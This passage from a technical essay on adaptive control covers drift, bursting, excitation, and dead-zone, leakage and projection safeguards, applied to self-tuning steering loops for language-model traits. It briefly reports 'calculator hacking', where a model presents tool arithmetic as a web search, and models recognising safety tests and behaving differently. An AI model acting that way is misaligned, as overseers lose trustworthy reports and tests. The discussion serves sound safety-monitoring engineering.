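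The test also shows that slow adaptation does not always prevent drift. Kokotovic and colleagues found that drift can occur at arbitrarily low adaptation gains, even when the signal is varied, if too much of its energy lies at the bad frequencies. In that case, adapting more slowly only delays the failure.

They suggest filtering out frequencies known to be bad before the signals reach the update. Rohrs and colleagues wrote that filtering would not work, but they were considering loops with persistent disturbances. This test assumes that there are no such disturbances, that the loop is stable with its settings frozen, and that the settings do not affect φ. In a real adaptive loop the settings do affect φ, so the result holds only near a given operating condition. It cannot be used to determine what happened in the MIT simulations, where the settings changed quickly and by large amounts.

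*Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* analyses five routes to instability, including drift and adapting too fast. Later designs can prevent drift. Karafyllis and Krstic (2023) prove this in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* for a controller that stops adapting near the setpoint and doesn't need to know the disturbance's size. However, Polderman and Mareels note in *Two scale high gain adaptive control* that existing fixes can keep the loop from reaching its setpoint even when there is no disturbance.

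### What could cause drift in a steering loop

The steering experiments described so far did not track a self-adjusted gain over a long run, so the following is inference from the mathematics. It assumes a steering loop that uses the same update as the scalar example and keeps its gain from one conversation to the next.

A biased probe could act as the constant disturbance. If the probe always reads b too high, the controller works with y = x + b, and the equation for the plant becomes

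dy/dt = (1 − k)y − b.

The bias b enters the loop exactly as a disturbance of −b would, so a bias of 0.1 gives the same drift as before. The trait settles at about −b, and increasing the gain cannot correct this error. The loop still seems to be reaching its setpoint because the reading y approaches zero.

A changing mix of users could make the disturbance swing back and forth. On the axis that Lu and colleagues measured, for example, conversations about coding gave different readings from conversations about emotional troubles. If one kind were more common by day and the other by night, the disturbance could average zero, but the gain would still rise because the update squares the deviation. A slow swing of 0.1 in either direction would raise (k − 1)³ half as fast as a constant disturbance of 0.1.

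Delayed feedback could have the same effect as the unmodelled lags. Even without a delay, correcting the model only once per token limits the gain. If each token counts as a tenth of a time unit, the loop is stable only for gains below 21, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 would raise the gain to that limit after about 2.7 million tokens. If each correction used the reading from one token earlier, the limit would fall to 10, and the gain would reach it after about 240,000 tokens. A single reply is usually much shorter, but a busy service could produce that many tokens in a short time.

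User ratings can arrive days late. The averaging test indicates that this would matter once the delay exceeds a quarter of a cycle, which is 42 hours for a weekly pattern of use. If the software multiplied today's signal by an error calculated from ratings two days old, the weekly part of the signal would push the setting the wrong way. Storing each rating with its conversation, and using the signal from that conversation in the update, would avoid this fault.

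Not every self-adjusting loop would drift without limit. Xuan and colleagues' assistant, for example, has built-in limits on its steering strengths. Operators of a loop without such limits would need to record the gain as well as the error, because the error could keep shrinking until the loop became unstable.

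## Too little information and bursting

In the 1970s and early 1980s, engineers reported adaptive controllers that ran well for about a week, briefly oscillated violently, and then recovered. *Bursting in adaptive hybrids* (Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs, 1989) describes the same pattern in telephone echo cancellers, which learn to subtract the echo of a caller's voice from the line. Long periods of good cancellation alternated with short bursts of wild oscillation.

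Bursting requires an update that can lower a setting as well as raise it, unlike the one in the scalar example. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used updates of this kind can burst. In his account, a plant that stays at its setpoint gives the controller too little information to keep its settings at the right values. He suggested feeding the plant more varied signals as a remedy.

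### Two unknowns and one equation

A plant with two unknown numbers is enough to follow the account step by step:

dy/dt = −cy + bu.

Here y is the output, u is the push, b is the strength of the response and c is the rate at which the output falls back to zero by itself. Both b and c are really 1, but the controller has only its estimates, b̂ and ĉ. The designer wants a bandwidth of 2, meaning that deviations from the setpoint r should die out at a rate of 2. The controller therefore applies

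u = −ky + (2/b̂)r, with k = (2 − ĉ)/b̂.

With correct estimates, k is 1 and the closed-loop pole, the rate at which a deviation grows or shrinks, is −2.

At a steady setpoint, dy/dt is zero and the plant's equation reduces to cy = bu. The output y and the push u are equal, so b and c must be equal too, but the data don't determine their value. If noise makes the estimates of b and c differ, a prediction error appears and the update corrects it, but if noise moves both estimates by the same amount, there is no error and the update doesn't correct them.

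The estimates can therefore drift along the line b̂ = ĉ. Random steps of 0.1 per hour typically add up to about 0.5 after a day and 1.3 after a week, which is enough to move b̂ from 1 to below zero. On this line the actual pole is −(1 + k), which equals −2/b̂.

| Both estimates | Gain k | Actual pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 19 | −20 |
| −0.1 | −21 | +20 |

As the estimates shrink towards zero, the loop at first corrects deviations faster. If the push also passes through two unmodelled lags of 0.1, as in the earlier drift calculation, the loop becomes unstable once b̂ falls below about 0.08. Even without these lags, it becomes unstable when b̂ turns negative, because the controller then pushes in the wrong direction. At a pole of +20, a deviation doubles every 0.035 time units.

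The instability also supplies the missing information. On the line b̂ = ĉ, the error in the predicted rate of change is

(1 − b̂)(u − y).

At the setpoint, u equals y, so this error is zero whatever b̂ is. During the burst, u and y move apart. With b̂ at −0.1, a deviation of only 0.01 produces an error of 0.22, and the update moves the estimates back towards 1. Once the loop settles, the information disappears again and the estimates start wandering again.

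### Persistence of excitation

Engineers can state persistence of excitation, the condition that signals stay varied enough, as an inequality. Let w be the list of signals that the settings multiply, here (u, −y). Jenkins and colleagues give a definition equivalent to the following. There must be a window length T and a positive number μ such that

∫ (v·w)² dτ ≥ μ,

with the integral running from t to t + T, for every starting time t and every direction v of length one.

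A direction v is one way the estimates could be wrong together, and v·w is the prediction error that mistake would cause. The inequality requires every combination of mistakes to produce a noticeable total error within every window. At a steady setpoint, w is (r, −r). If both estimates are too high by the same amount, v·w stays at 0, so the condition fails. Varied data during start-up do not help later, because the condition must hold in every window.

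As a rule of thumb, the number of frequencies in the signal limits how many settings it can determine. As in the MIT example, a constant determines one setting and a sine wave two, because the plant changes both the size and the timing of the wave. Each further frequency adds two more, so five settings need at least a constant and two sine waves of different frequencies. Halving the size of the signal cuts the integral to a quarter, so the estimates converge about four times as slowly.

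Designers choose the command, but the condition applies to signals inside the loop, which also depend on the settings being learned. Jenkins and colleagues show that a varied command therefore guarantees only a weaker form of the condition, in which T and μ depend on where the loop starts.

Excitation can also be present but too weak. Espana and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, study a controller that learns a single setting θ, for which any constant setpoint other than zero should be enough. Their plant and controller are

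y(t+1) = ay(t) + u(t) + d, u(t) = −θy(t) + r,

where d is a constant disturbance and a is unknown. The correct θ is a, but the output stays at the setpoint r only if θ = a + d/r, and the update therefore moves θ towards that value. Once θ is there, each step multiplies any deviation by −d/r. With a disturbance of 0.5 and a setpoint of 1, deviations halve. With a setpoint of 0.2, they grow 2.5 times per step.

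In the second case, θ drifts slowly until the loop becomes unstable and the output bursts. The output is then so large that the disturbance hardly matters, and the update quickly moves θ back to stable values, where the drift starts again. The bursts may eventually give way to a steady oscillation if the disturbance and the setpoint have the same sign, but they can continue indefinitely if the signs differ. Espana and Praly point out that a regulator normally works with the disturbance and the setpoint both close to zero, where a small change in either can switch the loop from good behaviour to bursting.

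### A limit on every algorithm of this kind

A cleverer update rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, considers any algorithm that learns from past data at a finite speed, keeps its estimates within a known range and finds the right settings when the data are exact and varied. He proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can make such an algorithm burst again and again, with errors as large as

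(largest signal) × (largest possible error in the settings) + (disturbance limit).

The proof shows how an algorithm's ability to learn correctly from exact data can lead it to a large error. Suppose the true setting is 1, the allowed range is −4 to 4 and the disturbance cannot exceed 0.01 in size. While the signal is only 0.002, a disturbance of −0.01 makes the measured output −0.008, exactly what a setting of −4 would produce with no disturbance. The algorithm must therefore converge to −4. If the signal then rises to 1 and the disturbance switches to +0.01, the algorithm predicts −4 but the output is 1.01, an error of 5.01.

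With a disturbance limit of 0.001, the same construction still gives an error of 5.001. The signal has to be ten times weaker during the quiet period, and a gradient update would take about a hundred times as long to reach the wrong setting. Reducing noise therefore makes bursts rarer but not much smaller, while narrowing the range of possible settings does reduce their size.

Tsakalis also proves that bursts can occur without a disturbance if the plant changes slowly. When the signal is zero, every setting predicts the output equally well, so the estimator is what he calls "blind" to changes in the plant. The error appears when the signal returns, however slowly the plant changed.

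These are worst cases built from chosen inputs, so they do not indicate how often bursts occur in practice. But Tsakalis simulates a complete control loop in which bursts recur. The plant is dy/dt = u + d, and the correct controller is u = r − y. During 85 time units of weak commands, the disturbance is −5y, which pushes the output toward zero. The controller compensates by learning approximately u = r + 4y. For the next 15 time units, the command is larger and the disturbance is absent, so the learned controller amplifies deviations, initially by about 55-fold per time unit. The loop bursts at the start of each such phase, and the bursts do not fade over repeated cycles.

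Keeping the estimates within a range stops the error from becoming infinite, but Praly warns in *Oscillatory Behaviour and Fixes in Adaptive Linear Control* (1988) that "bounded" does not mean "stable" or "satisfactory".

### Bursts from noisy settings

Bursts can also arise without a slow drift towards instability. Sensor noise enters the update and makes the settings fluctuate, and Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, represents this with a deviation x whose rate of return is itself random:

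dx = (−dt + dw₁)x + dw₂.

The noise w₁ shakes the coefficient, with strength r₁₁, and w₂ is ordinary noise of strength r₂₂. If the two are independent, the long-run variance of x is

r₂₂/(2 − r₁₁).

Without coefficient noise, the variance is half of r₂₂. It doubles at r₁₁ = 1 and becomes infinite as r₁₁ reaches 2. The average deviation returns to zero at the same rate in every case, so checking only averages would not reveal the growing variance.

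Large excursions also become much more common than in a normal distribution with the same variance. According to Åström's formula for the distribution, at r₁₁ = 1 the deviation is more than five standard deviations from zero about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 0.00006% for a normal distribution. If the two noises are correlated, as they may be when one sensor feeds both the controller and the update, the bursts go mainly in one direction.

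### Scarce cases in a well-behaved deployment

Applying these results to steering is again an inference from the mathematics. Suppose that a trait's reading is

reading = s + gm,

where m is the push, s is the level without steering and g is the rise per unit of push. If s is 0 and g is 0.5, a push of 2 holds the reading at a setpoint of 1. While the push stays at 2, the controller cannot distinguish these values from s = 3 and g = −1, which predict the same reading and call for the same push. If an operator raises the setpoint to 1.5, the correct push is 3. A controller with the wrong pair would reduce the push to 1.5, and the reading would fall to 0.75.

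Such a controller needs conversations in which the trait departs from its setpoint, and these are rare when the model behaves well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several of OpenAI's models misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT use. In one fault, "calculator hacking", the model does arithmetic with its browser tool but presents this as a web search. GPT-5.4 did this at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. At that rate, a controller would need about 284,000 conversations to collect 100 cases. If steering then removed 90% of the cases, collecting the next 100 would take about 2.8 million conversations, so more effective steering would leave the controller with less information about its own settings.

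Other faults are common enough to avoid this problem. *Wink* (2026) reports that about 29% of 42,920 coding-agent sessions contained misbehaviour, most often a failure to follow instructions or a failed tool call. A controller tuned to those faults would have plenty of cases, though it would still need to vary its push to separate s from g.

Something other than the controller may also hold a trait steady during the quiet period, as the disturbance did in Tsakalis's simulation. If regular users of a service correct the model's tone themselves, the controller could learn a gain that suits the model and those users together. That gain could be wrong for new users who do not correct the tone.

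### Traits that move together

A loop that steers several traits needs a separate estimate of each push's effect. Suppose two pushes vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ. The information in the data about their combined effect is proportional to 1 + ρ, and the information about the difference between their effects is proportional to 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.98, estimating the difference takes 99 times as much data as estimating the combined effect with the same precision, and at a correlation of 1 the difference can't be estimated at all.

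The traits may also be hard to separate in the model's behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference, and tested them in 1,800 agent runs. All five mainly changed whether the model acted independently or asked the user. At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector cut requests to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

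Some of this overlap comes from the measurements. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user and as deferential if it asked at least once, so the two scores are exact opposites, and a controller would gain no information by using both. The experiment also found no measurable effect from adding the autonomy vector only while the model was writing, and not while it processed the prompt. Varying the vector's strength only during writing would therefore give a controller no information about how the vector works when added while the model processes the prompt.

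*PERSONA* (2026) found a milder side effect. Its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.601, yet steering towards nervousness moved carelessness only 18% as much as nervousness itself. A controller could learn an effect of that size and allow for it. However, *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that vectors built by different methods for the same behaviour can have different side effects. A loop that revises its vectors may therefore have to relearn their side effects after each revision.

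More varied prompts may not be enough to determine a vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors in two models. Trait scores hardly changed on average, and switching to new topics and genres did not reliably identify one correct vector. They explain that many directions in the activations do not affect later layers, so we cannot infer a vector's component in those directions from the model's behaviour.

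The added directions changed the models' next-token scores, so the later layers did not ignore them, and drift along them may not be harmless. In the Qwen model, they shifted those scores by between 85% and 105% as much as the original steering vector did, even though the trait classifiers detected little difference. A controller that measured only one trait could therefore let its vector drift in a direction that changed other behaviour.

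### Pausing adaptation

The simplest remedy is to stop updating when the data contain too little information. In the two-unknown example, freezing both estimates while the setpoint is steady would keep them from wandering. Software can check for persistent excitation by computing the integral in its definition over a recent window, and allow updates only if the integral's smallest value over all directions exceeds a threshold.

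Hägglund, in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*, draws the same conclusion from industrial practice: "One must only adapt during excitation." Signal size alone is a poor test of excitation, because disturbances also produce large signals and can mislead the update. His controllers instead check whether rapid movements in the push and the output go in the same direction. They do after a setpoint change but not after a disturbance, so the controllers adapt only when the directions match.

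Hägglund also recommends pausing adaptation while the loop oscillates, since sticky valves can cause oscillations that lead to bad tuning. In Anderson's example, that rule would prevent the recovery, because freezing the estimates at −0.1 during a burst would keep the pole at +20. A controller that pauses adaptation during oscillation therefore also needs stable settings to fall back on.

Espana and Praly consider freezing the settings less likely than other fixes to make bursting worse. They suggest doing so when the average change in the settings becomes very small, a sign of slow drift. But a controller with frozen settings cannot follow a plant that changes during the freeze, as in Tsakalis's second proof. If misbehaviour is rare, a steering loop's settings might stay frozen almost all the time and be outdated when the loop is needed.

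### Learning fewer settings

A controller that learns fewer settings needs less varied data. In the two-unknown example, if the designer fixes b̂ and the controller learns only ĉ, the steady setpoint determines ĉ and the estimates can no longer drift along the line. The fixed value of b̂ does not have to be accurate. It mainly needs to have the right sign and not be close to zero. If the designer chooses 1.5 instead of the true value of 1, the controller learns ĉ = 1.5 and the pole is −1.33, so the loop is stable but a third slower than intended.

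For steering, Yap's results suggest learning one gain for the shared tendency to act independently, instead of a separate gain for each of the five traits. The designer would measure the sign and approximate size of the response before release and keep them fixed. The controller could then no longer correct one trait without affecting the others, although it may never have been able to. Bursting would still be possible, since the controller that Espana and Praly studied burst with only one setting.

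### Testing on purpose

Anderson's remedy is to add varied signals, which supply the missing information. In the steering example, the software could alternate between pushes of 1 and 3. The readings would be 0.5 and 1.5, which give g = 0.5 and s = 0. But half the conversations would be under-steered and half over-steered. Espana and Praly make the same objection for machines, noting that a loop with enough added excitation may no longer meet its original objective.

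Smaller variations in the push do less harm but need more data. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 1, measuring g to within 0.05 (one standard error) takes about 400 conversations when the push varies by 1 in either direction, and about 40,000 when it varies by 0.1. An operator might accept either option when steering tone, but when the steering guards against dangerous advice, even a small test means deliberately weakening a safeguard for real users.

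Test prompts written to provoke bad behaviour avoid exposing users to it, but the model may respond differently if it recognises the prompts as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Gains tuned on conventional tests might therefore suit the way the model behaves when it detects a test, rather than the way it behaves in ordinary use.

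Williams and colleagues propose a more realistic way to test offline. They take real conversations, remove identifying details, keep everything up to a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply, which no user sees. On three measures of test awareness, the replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. They did not test steering, but an operator could replay the same conversations at several steering strengths and measure the response to each, including strengths too weak or too strong to use on live traffic.

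Testing a tool-using model by replaying conversations with live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaking data. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and read-only network services. When a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have those aids, the figure fell to 11.6%.

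Estimates from replays can still be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate, mainly because the replay environment differed from the live one. A sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This sample would help a tuner, which needs many examples of the fault more than an accurate rate.

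Each replay also ends after one reply, so it leaves out the user's response. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that user responses carry much of the feedback across turns. Replays could therefore help set a gain for steering within a reply, but they would provide much less information about a loop that adjusts itself over a whole conversation.

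## Dead zones, leakage, projection and other limits on the update

One way to restrain a self-adjusting loop is to pause adaptation when the data are poor. Other safeguards change the update rule itself, so that small errors cannot keep pushing a setting in one direction. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists four such safeguards for controllers whose adjustable settings are neural network weights: dead zones, projection and two forms of leakage.

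Each limit on the update can be tested on the same scalar example. With a constant disturbance of 0.1, the example's unprotected gain reaches 15.4 after 100,000 time units and crosses the lag limit of 16.2 after about 117,000. The figures below for this loop are calculated from its equations, not measured on a steered model.

### Dead zones

Peterson and Narendra introduced the dead zone into adaptive control in 1982. The controller updates its gain only while the deviation is larger than a threshold δ:

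dk/dt = x² if |x| > δ, and 0 otherwise.

With a disturbance d, the deviation settles at d/(k − 1), so it falls to δ when k = 1 + d/δ. For d = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, a slowly rising gain stops at 1.5. A gain that rises quickly can end up higher. If the gain starts at zero and the deviation at 0.1, the gain reaches about 2.2 by the time the deviation falls back below 0.2, and the gain then stays at that value.

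The drawback is lower accuracy. At a gain of 1.5, the deviation stays at 0.2 permanently, twice the size of the disturbance, and the controller does not reduce it.

The designer also has to know how large the disturbance can be. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, set the threshold slightly above an upper bound on the disturbance. In the scalar example, a threshold below the disturbance can still stop the gain from rising, because a higher gain makes the deviation smaller. A threshold of 0.05 would stop the gain at 3, but one of 0.005 would let it rise towards 21, past the lag limit.

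Noise in the probe is more dangerous because no gain can remove it. Suppose each reading is off by 0.3 in a random direction. Even when the trait is at its setpoint, the reading falls outside a dead zone of 0.2, so the update never stops. The gain rises by roughly 0.09 per time unit and passes 16.2 after about 160 time units. An operator would need to measure the probe's noise before choosing the threshold, and measure it again if the mix of users changed.

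Tsakalis tested a dead zone in the simulation described earlier, in which weak commands and a disturbance caused the controller to learn a destabilising rule. He set the threshold at 0.6, just above the disturbance's maximum of 0.5. He also subtracted the threshold from the error, so that the update started small instead of switching on at full strength. The bursts became much smaller, but the error during the strong commands rose to nearly 2, close to the worst case he had calculated. Without the dead zone, the error was large only briefly, at the start of each strong-command phase. His analysis also provides no comparable guarantee for dead zones when the plant changes over time.

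### A dead zone without a known disturbance

The controller that Karafyllis and Krstic designed uses a dead zone but needs no bound on the disturbance. Its gain ρ follows

dρ/dt = Γ × max(V − r, 0),

where V measures the size of the deviation, r is the size the designer will accept and Γ sets the speed. The gain rises until V is below r and then stops. This works for any bounded disturbance because enough gain can always suppress it, as in the scalar example.

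On an unstable plant with two variables, a dead-zone controller brought both variables close to zero, with and without a disturbance of 3 cos 10t, and its gain levelled off within about two time units. A leakage controller tested on the same plant failed to do so in either case. The comparison probably overstates the dead zone's advantage, since the leakage was strong and the two controllers adapted at different speeds.

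The guarantee depends on the disturbance entering the plant where the push does, so that the push could cancel it if the controller knew its value. Karafyllis and Krstic show what happens otherwise with the plant

dx₁/dt = x₂ + d, dx₂/dt = u.

Holding x₁ constant requires x₂ to equal −d, so no controller can keep both variables within a limit chosen in advance if d can be arbitrarily large.

Unmodelled lags are a second difficulty. In the scalar example with two lags of 0.1, a dead zone of 0.2 protects the loop only while the disturbance is below about 3. A larger disturbance drives the gain past 16.2 before the deviation is small enough to stop the update. Karafyllis, Aslanidis and Krstic (2026), in *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems*, extend the method to plants with neglected, unmeasured behaviour. In their equations the output drives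 this neglected part, so they do not cover a hidden lag between the controller and the plant, like the two in the scalar example.

### Leakage

Ioannou and Kokotovic proposed a steady pull on the setting, known as leakage or sigma-modification:

dk/dt = x² − σk.

The pull grows with the gain, so it eventually balances the squared deviation. With the deviation at d/(k − 1), the balance occurs where

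k(k − 1)² = d²/σ.

For σ = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1, which gives a gain of 1.75 and a permanent deviation of 0.13. With a weaker leak, the gain settles at a higher value and the deviation at a lower one, 5.3 and 0.023 for σ = 0.0001.

The designer does not need a bound on the disturbance to know that the gain will stay finite, but a finite gain may still be too high. For example, at σ = 0.01, a disturbance of 10 would balance the leak at a gain of about 22.

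Leakage has a drawback even when nothing disturbs the plant, because it pulls the setting towards zero whether or not zero is a good value. Karafyllis and Krstic show that, for a wider class of plants, the error ends inside a region whose size depends partly on σ times the square of the unknown parameters. In *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), they stress that a guarantee of ending near a target is useful only with a figure for how near. With leakage, the designer cannot calculate that figure without knowing the parameters the controller is meant to learn.

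### Bursts caused by leakage

This goes wrong in the scalar example with no disturbance. The loop starts with a deviation of 1 and a gain of 0. At first, the gain rises to about 2.4 and the deviation shrinks towards zero, much as they do without leakage. The squared deviation then becomes too small to offset the leak, and the gain decays by 1% per time unit.

After about 90 time units the gain falls below 1, the edge of stability. The deviation is by then extremely small and needs time to grow back, so the gain keeps falling, to about 0.3, before the deviation is large enough to affect the update. At roughly 210 time units the deviation jumps to about 0.7 and pushes the gain back up to 1.7. The next burst in the deviation comes about 120 time units later and reaches just under 0.5.

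The loop settles where the gain is exactly 1 and the deviation is √σ, or 0.1. Near that point, it oscillates with a period of about 44 time units, and each swing is 20% smaller than the one before. The unprotected loop would bring the deviation to zero.

Noise would restart the growth sooner and make the second burst smaller. With less noise in the plant, the gain in this loop therefore falls further before the controller gets any sign that the gain is too low.

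Researchers found such behaviour soon after leakage came into use. Hsu and Costa concluded in *Bursting Phenomena in Continuous Adaptive with a Forgetting Factor* (1986) that some established results needed revision. In their journal article, *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (1987), they state that leakage alone may cause bursting. Kuznetsov and Piccardi studied a one-lag plant whose disturbance or command repeats regularly in *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system* (1994). Leakage kept every trajectory bounded, as the theory predicts, but the repeating input could still produce chaotic behaviour.

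Much of the trouble comes from the choice of zero as the default. If the leak pulls towards a gain k₀, the rule becomes

dk/dt = x² − σ(k − k₀).

With k₀ = 2, which stabilises this plant, the undisturbed deviation goes to zero and the gain returns to 2. With the disturbance of 0.1, the gain settles at 2.47 and the deviation at 0.07, about half the deviation under leakage towards zero. The designer must already have a setting that works, as the engineers of the Space Launch System did when they let its adaptive factor return to 1.

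Letting the steering strength decay to a default of zero, or no steering, is safe if the trait needs correction only occasionally. If the model needs constant steering, the strength would decay while the trait is absent, the trait would return, and the controller would have to correct it again. The assistant built by Xuan and colleagues could in principle show this cycle, because its steering strengths decay.

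### Error-weighted leakage

Narendra and Annaswamy made the leak proportional to the size of the error, a change known as e-modification:

dk/dt = x² − σ|x|k.

The update raises the gain k when the size of the deviation, |x|, is above σk and lowers it when |x| is below σk. With σ = 0.01 and a disturbance of 0.1, the gain settles at 3.70 and the deviation at 0.037, less than a third of the error under ordinary leakage.

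The leak also shrinks as the error shrinks. Starting from a deviation of 1 and a gain of 0, the undisturbed loop reaches a gain of about 2.4 and stays there while the deviation goes to zero, so the later bursts do not occur. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* prefers this form for the same reason. If the signals are varied and the network can represent the unknown part of the plant exactly, the leak does not stop the weights from reaching their ideal values.

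With error-weighted leakage, the scalar loop still has a resting point at a gain of 1 and a deviation of σ, here 0.01, and a loop that starts very close to that point will stay near it. Because the leak disappears with the error, it also provides no pull towards a safe default during quiet periods. If noise moves two estimates together in a way that causes no error, as in the earlier example with two unknowns, the leak does not bring them back.

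### Projection

Projection keeps the setting inside a region that the designer fixes in advance. If the setting is a single gain with an upper limit of 5, the software applies the ordinary update and replaces any result above 5 with 5. With several settings, it moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed region. Gaudio and colleagues describe a smoother version, which scales down outward updates as the setting approaches its limit. If the scaling starts at 4, the software applies 53% of an outward update at 4.5 and none of it at 5, while inward updates keep their full size.

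In the scalar example, the gain drifts upward for about 2,100 time units and stops at 5. The deviation is then 0.025, and the gain is well below the lag limit. Unlike leakage, projection has no effect until the setting nears the edge of the set, so it does not disturb a loop that is working properly.

The drift continues until it reaches the limit, so a designer should expect the loop to operate at the limit most of the time and should test it there. A limit of 20 would look harmless in a short trial but would give no protection, because the loop becomes unstable at 16.2.

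The set must also contain a value that stabilises the plant. With a limit of 0.8, the controller cannot reach the required gain of 1, and any deviation doubles about every 3.5 time units. A limit of 5 fails in the same way if the plant changes and needs a gain of 6. If engineers know the plant only roughly, no limit may be both high enough to stabilise the worst possible plant and low enough to keep the system stable despite its lags.

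Capping the gain does not cap the push, because the push also grows with the deviation. Even with the gain capped at 5, a deviation of 2 can produce a push of 10. If steering software caps only the push, the gain can still drift, and the drift becomes visible only when the capped push starts switching between its extremes.

Tsakalis's earlier result adds a reason to keep the set small, since the largest possible burst grows with the set's size. He also simulated a controller that shrinks the set as it runs. A second estimator maintains an ellipsoid that contains every setting consistent with the data so far and with a known bound on the noise. The main estimator must stay inside both the original set and the ellipsoid.

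The first burst was about as large as with a fixed set, because the early data ruled out very little. Later bursts were much smaller, and the error converged to zero once the disturbance stopped, which it did not do with the dead zone. The ellipsoid method requires more knowledge than any other safeguard here, including a bound on the noise at every instant from the start. If the noise ever exceeds that bound, the constraints can contradict one another and the estimator must restart. The method also assumes that the plant does not change.

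### Normalization and slower adaptation

A large signal can cause an update so large that it overshoots every reasonable setting. Normalization divides the update by a measure of the signal's size:

dk/dt = x² / (1 + x²).

The gain can now rise by at most 1 per time unit. The benefit is clearest in the step-by-step version of the scalar example, where each new deviation is 2 − k times the last. If the update is only halved, the deviations run 1, 2, 3, −1.5, 7.5 and then diverge. Dividing the halved update by 1 + x² as well makes the deviation peak at 4.7 and then die out, and the gain settles at about 2.4.

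However, normalization slows the response when a deviation needs quick correction. In the continuous loop, a starting deviation of 10 grows to about 16.5 with normalization, but only to 10.05 without it, because the gain then rises almost at once.

Normalization does not prevent drift, because once the loop has settled, x² is about 0.001 or less, and dividing it by 1.001 barely changes it. Normalization does not remove bursting either. Åström gives an example with one learned setting, a normalized update and a constant offset a that the designer left out. With the adaptation gain and damping constant both at 0.1 and a setpoint of 1, his equations have a stable resting point for positive offsets up to about 0.95. Above that, the resting point is unstable, and his simulations of one such case show repeated bursts. The normalized update slows the approach to the bad setting but does not change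 where that setting is.

Slower adaptation multiplies every update by a constant γ < 1. The drift formula becomes (k − 1)³ ≈ 0.03γt, so with γ = 0.01 the gain reaches the lag limit after 11.7 million time units instead of 117,000. That may be longer than anyone will run the loop, in which case slower adaptation is a good solution. But the controller also reacts more slowly, by the same factor, when the plant really changes, and an unstable plant can build up a large deviation in the meantime. Slower adaptation also only delays the drift that Kokotovic and colleagues found at badly lagged frequencies.

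A designer can also reduce γ steadily, as machine-learning software often does. If γ = 1/(1 + t), the disturbance raises (k − 1)³ by only about 0.35 in the first 100,000 time units. By then the controller adapts at a hundred-thousandth of its original speed, so it is almost a fixed-rule loop.

### The safeguards compared

The table gives the results for the scalar example with a disturbance of 0.1. The dead-zone figures assume that the gain rises slowly. The last column gives the deviation that remains when the system starts from x = 1 and k = 0 with no disturbance.

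| Safeguard | Gain after 100,000 time units | Deviation | Time to reach the lag limit | Deviation without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 0.007 | about 117,000 | 0 |
| Dead zone, δ = 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | never | 0 |
| Leakage towards 0, σ = 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.13 | never | 0.1 |
| Error-weighted leakage, σ = 0.01 | 3.70 | 0.037 | never | 0 |
| Projection, k at most 5 | 5 | 0.025 | never | 0 |
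| Normalization | 15.4 | 0.007 | about 117,000 | 0 |
| Slower adaptation, γ = 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.032 | about 11.7 million | 0 |

The unprotected loop has the smallest deviation in the table, so someone who chose a rule by its error in a trial of this length would pick one of the two that are about to fail.

The rules fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to combine them. A limit of 5 still stops the gain if the dead zone fails because of probe noise, and a correctly sized dead zone may stop the gain before it reaches a limit that was set too high. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) shows that designers can add a dead zone and known parameter bounds to an existing adaptive controller. Radenkovic, Leininger and Lawrence (1993), in *Bursting Phenomena in the Adaptive Control of Time Varying Systems*, prove that projection and normalization together keep a changing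 plant stable without persistent excitation, as long as the plant changes slowly enough.

### Exponential stability without excitation

Most guarantees for protected loops promise only that signals stay bounded. Miller (2017), in *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, proves something considerably stronger for one kind of projected controller. Let φ(t) be the list of recent outputs and pushes, d the noise and r a weighted sum of recent commands. Then there are constants c and λ, with λ below 1, such that

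|φ(t)| ≤ cλᵗ |φ(0)| + Σ cλ^(t−1−j) (|r(j)| + |d(j)|),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps j. The effect of the starting state fades exponentially, and so does the effect of each past disturbance. The noise gain is also bounded, meaning that noise can add at most c/(1 − λ) times its own largest value. With c = 5 and λ = 0.9, for instance, noise of 0.01 could add no more than 0.5.

The result needs no persistent excitation, but it makes four other demands:

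- The plant is linear, with a known number of past outputs and pushes affecting the next output.
- Its true parameters lie in a known set that is convex and compact. Convex means that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set, and compact means that the set is bounded and includes its edges.
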